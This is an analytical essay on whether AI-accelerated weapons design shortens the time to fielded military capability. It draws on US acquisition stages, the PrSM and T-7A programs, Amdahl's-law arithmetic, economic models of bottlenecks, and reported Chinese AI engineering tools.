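# Does Faster AI-Assisted Weapons Design Mean Faster Fielded Military Capability?

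## How a weapon gets from design to the field

Weapons acquisition is the process that turns a military need into equipment that armed forces can use. It includes design, funding, contracts, trials, production, training and tactics, and a weapon is of little use in a war until all of these are in place. Artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten the time it takes to design weapons and their parts. Whether armed forces then get usable weapons sooner depends on which stages take up the most time.

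*Design uplift* is how much AI speeds up or improves the design of a weapon, leaving aside the later stages. *Fielding uplift* is how much AI shortens the time from a stated need to a weapon in usable service, or raises the number in service by a given date. If the later stages limit how quickly weapons are fielded, even a very large design uplift may add little military power, and a country with the best design tools may gain only a small lead from them. If design is the main limit, the same tools could shift a military balance within a few years.

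Most of the public data are American, so the phases and dates below are for the United States. Other countries also have to test, build and train, but perhaps in a different order and at a different speed.

### The stages in order

The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, sets out the standard American sequence in its guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Officials first analyze the need and compare possible solutions. After a decision point called Milestone A, the program moves on to prototypes, firmer requirements and a preliminary design. Full development begins at Milestone B. Contractors complete the design and run developmental tests to see whether the system does what its engineers intended. At Milestone C, officials approve production. The factory starts at a low rate during operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic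 conditions. A further decision allows full-rate production, and years of maintenance follow.

Design work happens at least twice in this sequence, producing a preliminary design before Milestone B and a complete one after it. Funding, training and doctrine have no phase of their own. Congress votes funds each year, and units train as equipment reaches them. Doctrine, an armed force's agreed way to use its weapons and organize its units, might not change until units have had the weapon for some time. The Pentagon also has a quicker route, the middle tier of acquisition, which has fewer formal steps and is meant to prototype or field a system within five years.

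### One missile's path

The Precision Strike Missile, or PrSM, took the standard route. It is a US Army ballistic missile that hits targets from 70 to more than 400 kilometers away, and it will replace an older missile with a range of 300 kilometers. It fits launchers the Army already has, so crews probably have less to learn than with a wholly new kind of weapon. The Army runs it as a major defense acquisition program, the US legal category for the most expensive weapon programs (those with more than $1 billion in research and development or $4.5 billion in purchases).

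PrSM passed Milestone A on March 31, 2017, according to *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, the fiscal 2020 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Army paid Lockheed Martin and Raytheon to build rival prototypes and fly them by March 2020. It validated a formal requirement in December 2018. On December 10, 2019, Lockheed Martin (2019) announced that its prototype had flown about 240 kilometers to a target area in New Mexico. The flight was roughly 90 days late. An Army general quoted in TWZ's *Lockheed Conducts First Test Of Its New Precision Strike Missile* blamed technical issues, a mishap at a facility and bad weather that delayed repairs there. Raytheon had technical problems with its components, missed the deadline and withdrew.

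By 2020 the program was already returning to an earlier stage, as the Army was rewriting the requirement to raise the missile's maximum range. The change also affected testing, because testers now had to find somewhere in the United States to fire a missile that far. One option was to fire it into the ocean.

Full development began with Milestone B in September 2021, and the stages after that overlapped heavily. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, dates the fielding of the first early missiles to September 2023, but qualification shots continued until April 2025. Soldiers did not carry out a limited user test until December 2024. In March 2025, the Army gave Lockheed Martin a production contract worth nearly $5 billion, as Defense Daily reported. Milestone C, the formal approval for production,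 followed in July, while the operational test was still under way. That test ended on September 26, 2025; *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series* (Ames, 2025) describes the launch of four missiles at a simulated staging area about 200 kilometers away.

Acquisition officials call this overlap of design, testing and production "concurrency." It saves time if the tests go well, but if they don't, the factory may have to change missiles it is already building. GAO considers such programs more prone to delay. PrSM had failures in the first phase of its operational test, and officials blamed them for a six-month delay to the full-rate production decision. The program has since overcome those failures. Major General Frank Lozano, who oversaw the Army's missile programs, still defended the fast timeline and expected the Army's other long-range weapons to follow its example.

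Test results also inform later stages. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* for fiscal 2025 asks the Army to pay for more test missiles, both to have enough shots to judge the weapon with confidence and to inform the Army's tactics and the number of missiles it buys. It also repeats an earlier request for shots against realistic countermeasures, to find out how much the jamming of satellite navigation degrades the missile. A unit can own PrSM and fire it correctly without those results, but its commanders would have to plan without knowing how well the missile works under jamming.

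The US first used the missile in combat in early 2026. *US launches Precision Strike Missiles in Iran war in first combat use* (Fletcher, 2026) reported the launches on March 4. Meanwhile, the design work had started again. *Army inks $1.2B contract with Lockheed for Precision Strike Missile* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that in September the Army signed a contract worth more than $1.2 billion for a second version, with a new seeker that lets it hit moving ships.

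### How to measure progress along the chain

A system reaches *initial operational capability* (IOC) when some units have it and can operate and maintain it. The entry *initial operational capability, initial operating capability* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, specifies that an adequately trained, equipped and supported unit must be able to use the weapon effectively. The system reaches full operational capability when every unit due to receive it can operate and maintain it.

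*Cycle time* runs from a program's official start to IOC. GAO now expects it to average just over 12 years for major US programs. The official start can come late. *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* explains that Milestone B formally initiates a program, after the analysis of needs and the early prototypes. For PrSM, DOT&E expected IOC between January and March 2026, about four and a half years after Milestone B and about nine years after Milestone A. In the years between the milestones, which cycle time leaves out, the two companies designed their prototypes and Lockheed Martin flew its own. AI could speed up this early work without changing the official cycle time, so cycle time alone is a poor measure of design uplift.

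Planned dates also need careful reading. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report gave the Army's expected IOC as summer 2025. A later report gave the last three months of 2025, and the fiscal 2025 report gave early 2026. Over the same period, the limited user test slipped by about a year and a half and the start of the operational test by at least eight months. The expected IOC date slipped by only about six months, which left less time between the tests and IOC.

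*Technology readiness levels* (TRLs) measure how mature a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the basic components work together in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in a simulated or other relevant setting. At level 7, a prototype that matches or nearly matches the planned system works in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. Level 9 requires success on real missions. GAO generally considers a technology mature at level 7 or higher, though it accepts level 6 for satellites because a demonstration in space is hard to arrange. A missile design that exists only on a computer ranks low on this scale, however good it is, because level 4 and above require hardware and trials. Programs sometimes move into production before all their critical technologies are mature. The Army reported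 that nine of PrSM's ten critical technologies were mature and expected the last to mature in fiscal 2026, but it had already approved production by then.

*Production lead time* is the time from contract award to first delivery of a weapon whose design is already finished. AI can shorten it by helping the factory and its suppliers, or indirectly, if designers have used AI to make the weapon easier to build.

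### A working missile, a usable force and a sufficient stock

An announcement that a country "has" a new weapon can mean that it has a first working unit, a first usable force, or a stock large enough to fight with. PrSM had a working unit in December 2019, when the prototype flew. DOT&E expected a usable force, or IOC, about six years later. As for the stock, the program office told GAO in 2026 that the Army had nearly 100 missiles and would receive more than 800 through fiscal 2030, over a decade after the first flight.

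People in the field do confuse first deliveries with IOC. In December 2023, Roaten (2023), writing for the defense publisher Janes, reported an Army announcement that the first PrSM deliveries marked the program's IOC. That was more than two years before the IOC date in DOT&E's later report, and Lockheed Martin planned to deliver three missiles by the end of that month. The Army's own label for these missiles was "early operational capability", which may explain the confusion. Anyone who dated PrSM's arrival from that announcement would conclude that the later stages took very little time.

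Producing equipment in large numbers does not guarantee a usable force either. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the US Army's program for an augmented-reality infantry headset produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions. The headsets fell short of what soldiers needed, and the Army is sending them to storage, though it may use a few for tests. After eight years and three acquisition efforts, the program had delivered no operational capability.

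The size of the stockpile a country needs depends on the war. The fighting with Iran in 2026 quickly depleted American munitions stocks. In CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles*, sources said that almost none of the country's long-range missiles remained. The Jerusalem Post's *Low stockpiles of US long-range precision missile raise concerns* reports that a new round of large attacks might therefore have to rely more on piloted bombing missions, with greater risk to the crews. In May, Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, described a window of vulnerability that would last until stocks had returned to their pre-war levels and then reached the higher levels that planners want. By November, Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short. When a missile is already in production, fixing such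 a shortage depends on output, and a faster design process would do little to help directly.

### The bottleneck view and the replies to it

According to the bottleneck view, the stages after design determine how quickly armed forces get new weapons. In the strong version of this view, a weapon designed in half the time would still reach its units on about the same date, because it would still have to wait for a test range, a contract or a factory. In the weak version, the weapon would arrive earlier, but by much less than the gain in design speed would suggest.

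Both forms rely on the idea of a *critical path*, the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's earliest finish. Shortening a task outside that chain does not bring the finish forward. The new radar for the US Navy's destroyers is an example. Radar production has outrun ship production, which GAO attributes both to late ships and to better manufacturing by the radar's maker. Eight finished radars and part of another are now in storage, at a cost of $1.6 million a year, and building the next one faster would not get it to sea any sooner. On the strong form, weapon design is usually outside the critical path, as radar production is here, whereas on the weak form it is on the path along with a great deal of other work.

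One reply is that design is often the slow step. Proponents can point to the Navy's Constellation-class frigate. The Navy started from an existing Italian ship and expected to make limited changes, but more than three years after construction began, the functional design was only 87 percent complete. The Navy had committed over $3.4 billion to six ships before finishing the design, and in November 2025 it cut the planned class from 20 ships to two. Proponents can also argue that later stages include design work. When a missile fails a test, engineers have to find the fault and redesign a part, and those months count as testing. If much of the time in later stages is really redesign, faster design would shorten those stages too.

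The other reply is that the later stages are slow, but AI will speed them up as well. The November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* from the U.S. Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) attributes slow delivery to "antiquated" acquisition processes and an "atrophied" industrial base, which is close to the bottleneck view. It proposes using AI to reduce administrative work, help plan purchases and get weapons delivered faster. Someone who holds the bottleneck view can answer that software may draft a contract file in an afternoon, but the rocket motor still has to be built in a factory and the missile still has to be flight-tested. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of the waiting time in real programs is due to paperwork, redesign and physical work.

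## Theory: how much one faster stage can shorten the whole

The bottleneck view rests on simple arithmetic that computer designers call Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the running time. The same reasoning applies to any job whose stages follow one another. A weapon program is roughly such a job, though it differs in ways that matter.

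### Amdahl's law for a weapon program

Suppose a program takes a total time T, and design takes up a share p of it. Design then lasts pT and everything else lasts (1 − p)T. If AI makes design k times faster, design time falls to pT/k and the rest stays as it was. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup of the whole program:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). If design takes a quarter of the time, no design tool can make the program more than 1.33 times faster. Faster design alone could halve the total time only if design took up at least half of it.

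The table applies this to a hypothetical 144-month program. The total is close to the average GAO expects for major US programs, but the division into stages is invented.

| Stage | Months without AI | Design ten times faster | Contracting and testing also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Design | 36 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Prototype | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Testing and fixes | 36 | 36 | 18 |
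| Production and training | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 144 | 111.6 | 81.6 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.29 | 1.76 |

Making design ten times faster saves 32.4 months. Getting a missile almost three years early is useful to an army, so the example fits the weak form of the bottleneck view better than the strong one. But the gains shrink quickly. Doubling the speed of design saves 18 months, and instant design would bring the total to 108 months, only 3.6 months shorter than in the tenfold case. If one country's tools made design ten times faster and a rival's made it a hundred times faster, the rival would field this weapon about three months sooner.

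Halving the time spent on contracting and testing saves 30 months, nearly as much as the tenfold design speedup. Two people can therefore accept the same formula and still make very different forecasts, if one expects AI to help only designers and the other expects it to help contract offices and test teams.

### Overlap, rework and queues

The formula assumes that each stage waits for the one before. Suppose that a supplier has to build a new rocket motor plant, which takes 72 months from the contract award. Design, prototype and testing happen at the same time and take 90 months, and production needs both the plant and a tested missile. Without AI, the plant is ready first and causes no delay. With design ten times faster, testing ends after 57.6 months, but production still has to wait for the plant. The program takes 126 months instead of 111.6. Speeding up design by more than a factor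 of two saves no additional time, because the plant is then on the critical path.

Overlap later in the sequence has the opposite effect. If the factory starts work 24 months before testing ends, the program takes 120 months before any design speedup, and design makes up 30 percent of that time. Making design ten times faster then cuts the total to 87.6 months, a 1.37-fold speedup.

The redesign that follows a failed test is a bigger problem for the formula, because better design can shorten the testing stage, which the formula treats as fixed. If a share f of test rounds fails and each failure forces another round, the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − f). Suppose half of all rounds fail, so that the 36 months of testing and fixes consist of two 18-month rounds on average. If AI makes design ten times faster and also catches enough faults on the computer that only one round in five fails,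 the average drops to 1.25 rounds, or 22.5 months, and the program takes 98.1 months (1.47 times faster).

Faster design could also cause more test failures, because engineers who can finish a design in weeks may try stranger ideas or trust a simulation that leaves out something important. If two rounds in three fail, testing takes 54 months on average and the program takes 129.6 months, so the extra testing cancels out more than half the time that faster design saved.

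Designers can also choose a weapon because it is easy to build. In the example, a missile with a commercial engine and few special parts might halve the time needed for production and training, saving 15 months even if design took as long as before. But such a missile may have a shorter range or a smaller warhead, which the armed force would have to accept.

Amdahl's formula describes a single program, but faster design will probably send more designs to the same test ranges, where they can form a queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average time in years from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both rates measured per year. If a range can complete ten test campaigns a year and eight arrive, each takes six months on average, including the wait. At nine a year the average is one year, and at nine and a half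 it is two years. At ten or more, the queue keeps growing. An armed force could therefore delay all its weapons by designing too many, unless officials screen out the weaker designs before they reach the range. AI might help with the screening if its simulations are good enough.

### Lavelle's argument about scarcity

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy aerospace engineering officer, extends this worry from test ranges to the whole process in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Lavelle argues that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step, from research to the factory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lavelle describes as able to do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection, would make it plentiful. Laboratories, production lines, test ranges and combat data would then become the scarce inputs, and the countries that had built them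 up would gain most from AI.

Lavelle wants the United States to prepare before AGI arrives. The government would move money from maintenance to production, and its steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons would pay for flexible factories. It would also build more test sites and connect every platform by satellite, so that designers quickly learn what goes wrong in combat. Lavelle's example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported its poor range and altitude performance, so engineers fitted the Merlin engine.

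The essay doesn't estimate how scarce any of these inputs is today, so it supports the bottleneck view only as a forecast. Its first premise also counts against that view, because if skilled people are the scarcest input in testing and manufacturing, AI should speed up those stages too, at least until the ranges and machine tools are in full use. Lavelle seems to accept this, and expects the whole cycle to accelerate.

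*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that strategic advantage may soon depend less on rare experts and more on plentiful computing power and energy. But its worked example is the search for new ways to factor large numbers, where a good idea is most of the product, which is not true of a missile.

### Weak links and where the savings go

Economists have studied the same problem in models where output depends on many tasks and no task can fully replace another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research and development as a set of such tasks, which can include design, prototyping and testing. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can.

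In one case in the paper, machines account for a third of spending, roughly the non-labor share in official figures, and become infinitely productive. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 2.25, given a middling assumption about how badly one scarce task holds back the rest. This factor is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. The first arises because abundant machine output partly makes up for scarcity in other tasks. The second arises because the laboratory can move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to the remaining tasks. If more of one task cannot make up for less of another at all, only the second gain remains, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

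A third is also probably too high, because it includes buildings, materials and laboratory equipment as well as computers. If AI can do only half of the non-labor tasks, the 2.25 falls to 1.44.

For weapons, much depends on whether the money saved can buy what is scarce. A program that spends less on engineers could pay for the extra PrSM test missiles that DOT&E has asked for, or for a second shift at a factory, but it could not quickly buy another test range.

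The results change a great deal if AI takes over the tasks that people do now. If infinitely good machines did 25 percent of today's human research tasks, progress could be up to four times faster. At 90 percent, it could be up to 225 times faster. Benjamin Jones expects large gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and perhaps modest ones where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) similarly distinguishes software, which AI can design and test thousands of times without physical trials, from drugs and computer chips, which need them. In this respect, a missile airframe is more like a drug than like the code that helps a drone resist jamming.

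Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this kind of model to the whole US economy and call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." They calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 18 percent. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They use 0.3, and with 0.75 output would more than triple. In their simulations, automation spreads over time, and growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, which happens around 2060 in the faster of their two main scenarios.

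### Organizations as the slow part

Some stages are slow because of rules and habits, and a model with fixed stage lengths can't account for changes in those rules. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They think people too often stop there, without asking whether trials could also be faster and which institutions would have to change.

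The stages in the table differ in how much a rule change could shorten them. A legislature can speed up contracting, for example, but not the curing of propellant. The potential for shortening a stage may also differ between peace and war. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds wide barriers to military AI in peacetime or a limited war, including entrenched culture, slow bureaucracy and a degraded industrial base. It expects a total war with a rival such as China to lower most of them, because political will would bring faster reviews and more research, although some technical and industrial problems would remain. If that is right, contracting would take less time in a major war than it does in peacetime programs, while the time needed to build a factory would change less.

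### If AI speeds up every stage

Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one stage. But if AI made all five stages of the example ten times faster, the program would take 14.4 months. The strongest argument against the bottleneck view is therefore that AI will replace skilled labor everywhere, including in factories and in building new ones.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that the supply of workers limits industrial growth today, since extra machines and factories would stand idle without them. An AI able to do all human cognitive work could also run robots, Binder argues, because machines under remote human control have done skilled physical work for decades. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others,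 Binder calculates that an economy without human labor would double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Military power follows from industrial capacity, so a two-year head start would mean four times the production of everything, including shells and drones.

The first doubling would be slower. Binder expects it to take several years because today's economy has few autonomous robots and a shortage of the machine tools to build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes the start as gradual, because people would have to help build the first advanced general-purpose robots.

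If AI can do 95 percent of tasks and people must do the rest, Binder says production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The formula that the weak-link economists Jones and Tonetti use gives a rise of about 3.6-fold with their elasticity of 0.3. Much of the gap arises because Binder assumes displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, while the formula holds the labor in those tasks fixed. Over a decade, Binder's assumption looks reasonable for the economy as a whole. It is harder to accept for the few people who certify warheads or run a missile range, because their jobs need clearances and long experience.

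Binder's conclusion depends mainly on AI being able to do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and to control robots well enough to do the physical work too. Binder says current systems are not close to this. The conclusion also requires the owners of the machines to reinvest much of what they produce, though reinvesting only half would still double output every 20 months. The calculation uses 2017 production methods and no new technology, so it describes making more of existing goods. It is therefore much more relevant to how many missiles a country could have by a given date than to how long a new missile would take to pass its tests.

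Some steps may also have a minimum length however capable the AI is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines such limits for AI that improves AI. For instance, a new generation of chipmaking machines cannot arrive arbitrarily fast. If each round of improvement has a minimum length, accelerating growth settles into a steady exponential. Weapon programs have similar limits. If testers need a full year to try a weapon in both summer and winter, the 14.4-month program takes 22.8 months, more than half of it testing. The program is still over six times faster than the original.

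*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) forecasts that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by automating the intellectual work, without robots. This forecast concerns cost more than time, but a military with a fixed budget could buy more weapons. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two space launch companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on delivering the product.

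Amdahl's reasoning also applies to these figures. If AI reduced the first two categories to nothing, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of delivering the product would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects part of this to come from cheaper components, such as the star trackers that satellites use to find their orientation. A star tracker can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost a few thousand, because the maker spreads the cost of research and qualification testing over few units. The forecast therefore depends on how much of that testing is analysis and paperwork, which AI might reduce, and how much is physical tests, such as those on a vibration table.

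Even a large increase in output or cut in cost might not give a country a decisive military lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that, to give the leading state a decisive advantage, AI far beyond human ability would have to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate, and that the state might gain no such advantage if the technology spread gradually. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a related reason for doubt: military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics makes it unlikely that AI will speed up manufacturing enough in the short term. Pimpale would reply that cheap satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors could threaten the nuclear deterrent, but this depends on the tenfold cost forecast.

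RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that becomes practically permanent because AI capability, its use in the economy and reinvestment reinforce one another. In the simulations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 40 to 60 percent of runs reached lasting dominance. The median time to dominance was about 10 years when AI progress sped up further AI progress, although some runs took as little as three. A major US weapon program that began at the start of the median run and progressed at the current average pace would still be about two years from IOC when that run reached dominance.

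## Demonstrations: how much AI has sped up weapons design

Applying Amdahl's formula to a real program requires a value for k, which is how many times faster AI makes design. A Chinese result from 2026 suggests a k of 60 or more, but only for bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction.

### A bearing in three minutes

On May 27, 2026, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on ChatBearing, a system that researchers at Chongqing University had presented in *Acta Armamentarii*, a leading journal of the Chinese weapons industry. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, summarized the article under its original headline, *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*. According to the summary, ChatBearing combines a language model with engineering calculation tools and a database of thousands of bearing records. It works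 out what a bearing has to do, calculates the loads, selects a bearing and predicts how long it will last, correcting its own errors as it goes.

The researchers reported that this took less than three minutes instead of several hours, and that the total weight of the bearings fell. If "several" means at least three, the speedup is at least 60-fold. They tried the system on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on drivetrains for electric vehicles.

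The same summary describes the traditional method as long trial and error, with expensive tests under extreme conditions. Those tests could hardly fit into a few hours, so the time saved is probably in calculation and selection. Engineers would still have to run a new gearbox on a test stand.

If a new helicopter needs 50 bearings and an engineer spends four hours on each, the work would take one person 200 hours, or five weeks. ChatBearing would do it in two and a half hours. But five weeks is less than 1 percent of a 12-year program, and the program would finish no sooner if other engineers were still working on the rotor. The benefit may be greater when designers change the gearbox layout, because each new layout changes the loads and someone has to redo the bearing calculations. With ChatBearing, one engineer could compare three layouts in a day, which would probably help more with reducing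 the gearbox's weight than with delivering it sooner.

Military use would also require China to build a separate, secure AI infrastructure. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, the country's defense organizations work on classified networks with no physical connection to the public internet, where current language models are mostly unavailable. Many of China's experiments with AI in defense engineering are still exploratory and limited to non-sensitive research.

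The headline's claim about weapon development is therefore best read as a forecast. SCMP has run similar headlines before. Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* describes a system that trained itself to analyze wind-tunnel experiments, which is useful but a small part of designing a weapon. The newsletter Pekingnology criticized the newspaper's science reporting in *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a review of nine stories.

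### Wings and general design tools

The apparent gain from AI also depends on the method it replaces. *Knowledge-Driven Aerodynamic Design Agent for Supercritical Airfoils* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Tsinghua University to design supercritical airfoils, wing sections shaped to reduce drag near the speed of sound. A model that handles both images and text takes the airfoil's shape and the speed of the air along its surface as input, then proposes a change. A fast aerodynamic program calculates the effect. The model is then trained on the result by reinforcement learning, which rewards better outcomes.

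In Li and colleagues' drag-reduction test, the system did about as well as a greedy search, an older automated method that takes whichever change helps most at each step. This is weak evidence of design uplift, because aerodynamic engineers have used automated searches for decades, and a new tool has to beat those searches before it saves them much time. Matching the older method may still count as a success, since the designers wanted a system that could use aerodynamic knowledge and explain its choices. In bearing selection, the reported baseline was an experienced engineer working for hours, which was much easier to beat.

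Whole aircraft are harder to design because the number of possible designs grows so quickly with the number of variables, a problem engineers call the "curse of dimensionality." With ten settings for each variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations and ten variables give ten billion. Asia Times' *China's AI leap elevating stealth fighter ambitions* relays an SCMP report that a team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center claims to have overcome this problem with new aircraft-design software. If the claim is true, designers could adjust many features of an aircraft together, instead of having to settle some of them early, as they do now. That would be a larger advance than faster bearing selection, though it would still produce only a design on a computer.

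Other researchers are building tools for engineering in general. In *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns a plain-language request into an adjustable model of a part, looks up relevant engineering knowledge and runs the software that checks and improves the design. They say it "semi-automates" the work, so people still have a role. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) similarly use a language model to coordinate the analysis that engineers carry out during product development.

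One obstacle is trust. In *LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that existing design tools of this kind lack the explainability and robustness of human designers, and propose a framework meant to fix this. The problem matters more for weapons than for most products because engineers have to convince certifiers that a part is safe. If nobody can explain why the software chose a particular shape, the time saved in design may be lost to longer reviews.

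### The T-7A: a fast first flight and a late trainer

Digital engineering raised much the same hopes in the 2010s as AI does now. Engineers would design a weapon in shared computer models, find its faults there and send the data straight to the factory. The T-7A Red Hawk, a jet trainer from Boeing and the Swedish company Saab, will replace the US Air Force's T-38, which is more than 60 years old. It is a useful test because enough time has passed to compare the speed of its early work with its later schedule.

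According to Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026), the jet went from firm concept to first flight in 36 months. This is the company's own figure, and it depends on when Boeing considered the concept firm. Calculating a speedup would also require knowing how long the same team would have taken with older methods. Still, the jet flew before the Air Force had picked a winner in its trainer competition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7A Red Hawk* dates the first flight to December 20, 2016. In 2018, the Air Force gave Boeing a $9.2 billion contract for 351 jets, 46 simulators and support.

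The Air Force originally planned for the T-7 trainer to reach initial operational capability (IOC) in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Trainer's IOC Slips Again, This Time to Spring 2027* reported that the Air Force moved the date to 2026 and then to early 2027. The service's budget documents gave a date of January to March 2028 (Defense One, March 2024). The start of production also slipped, to 2026, almost eight years after the contract, according to Defense One's *Air Force delays T-7 production but expects accelerated initial operational capability* (2025).

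Some of the delay came from faults that flight and ground tests revealed. EurAsian Times reports that in 2021 the Air Force identified "wing rock," in which the jet rolls unstably from side to side when its nose is high relative to the airflow. Flight tests at these high nose angles were still going on when the program reached Milestone C in spring 2026. The escape system, including the ejection seat, caused problems for longer, because early tests showed that it could endanger the crew. *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (Comoglio, 2026) describes the system's last high-speed sled test, which simulated an ejection at 550 knots. The test took place almost ten years after the jet's first flight, and the system still needed its final qualification.

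Other causes of delay had less to do with the aircraft's shape. GAO attributes the latest delays in developmental testing largely to extra engineering analysis, slow software and too few flyable test jets, due to spare parts shortages and maintenance staff problems. The contractor expected to need four more incremental software releases, then another release, before the jet had a usable initial capability. The ground simulators had projector problems, so the program switched to a slightly less mature projector system. Supply problems also helped delay production.

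The Air Force responded by overlapping the T-7A's developmental testing with its production. Rodney Stevens, who oversees the service's training programs, told NTSA, a trade association for military training and simulation, that finishing the tests first would have delayed the jet further. Brigadier General Matthew Leard, from the command that will use the jet, argued that it already roughly matched the T-38 and was better in some areas. The first jet for regular use reached Randolph, a Texas base, in December 2025. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force sets T-7A Red Hawk delivery and instructor conversion timeline* (2025) gives August 2027 as the target for initial operational capability there.

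That target is earlier than the 2028 date in the budget documents, but the Air Force has postponed some of the testing. It now plans to finish operational testing of the initial capabilities by April 2028 and the lowest-priority developmental tests by May 2029. The base could therefore declare IOC before testers have finished assessing whether the jet works as intended. DOT&E expected operational testing to begin in fiscal 2027. *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the jet was still awaiting formal entry into service, possibly in 2027.

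If the T-7A reaches IOC in August 2027 as scheduled, it will have taken about 164 months from firm concept. The 36 months before first flight were 22 percent of that. Even if Boeing had produced a flying prototype instantly, the whole process would have been only 1.28 times faster. The IOC date has slipped from the original plan by about as long as it took to get from firm concept to first flight.

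This only partly supports the bottleneck view, because several of the later problems were design problems. Boeing's models had not removed the wing rock or made the escape system safe, and software development continued long after the jet had flown. A better design tool might have found some of these faults before anyone built an aircraft. But the airflow that causes wing rock is hard to simulate, so a tool that only produced designs faster would probably not have fixed it. No design tool would have fixed the shortage of maintenance workers.

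### How many programs use digital engineering

Whether the T-7A counts as a digital aircraft also depends on definitions. Boeing credits a "digital thread" for the quick first flight, and its *First T-7A Red Hawk advanced trainer inducted into service* calls the jet "digitally designed, built and tested." GAO found that the program uses a digital model but has no digital thread and plans none. Boeing and GAO probably mean different things by the term. GAO's definition requires that the Air Force's testers and pilots have access to current data throughout the aircraft's life, and a manufacturer can connect its own design and factory data without providing that access.

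GAO applied its definitions to 48 expensive weapon programs in its 2026 assessment. The counts rely on what the programs reported and include tools they had only planned.

| Tool | What GAO means by it | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | A virtual version of the whole system that updates automatically with data from the real one | 4 of 48 |
| Digital thread | A framework that connects users and others involved to current data throughout the system's life | 7 of 48 |
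| Digital prototype | A complete virtual system for testing in simulated operating conditions | 4 of 48 |
| Connected physical prototype | A real prototype whose test data go into a digital twin or thread | 5 of 41 |

Four more programs had or planned a twin without real-time data, and another four had or planned a partial thread. The last row excludes seven programs, six of them because testing a prototype in space is difficult. Even the four programs with full twins were still working out how to carry out their plans. GAO's 2025 assessment had also found few programs planning twins or threads.

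These counts measure use, so they can't show how much time the tools save, but they suggest that military programs take up new design methods slowly. The Pentagon issued a digital engineering strategy in July 2018, but it required digital engineering only for programs that began after December 21, 2023, and those can get an exception. The Army's new helicopter engine had already passed its preliminary design review when the strategy appeared. The program still doesn't use digital engineering, and the Army told GAO that the tools, policies and skills were not mature enough when the program began. Production is due to start in fiscal 2029, more than a decade after the strategy.

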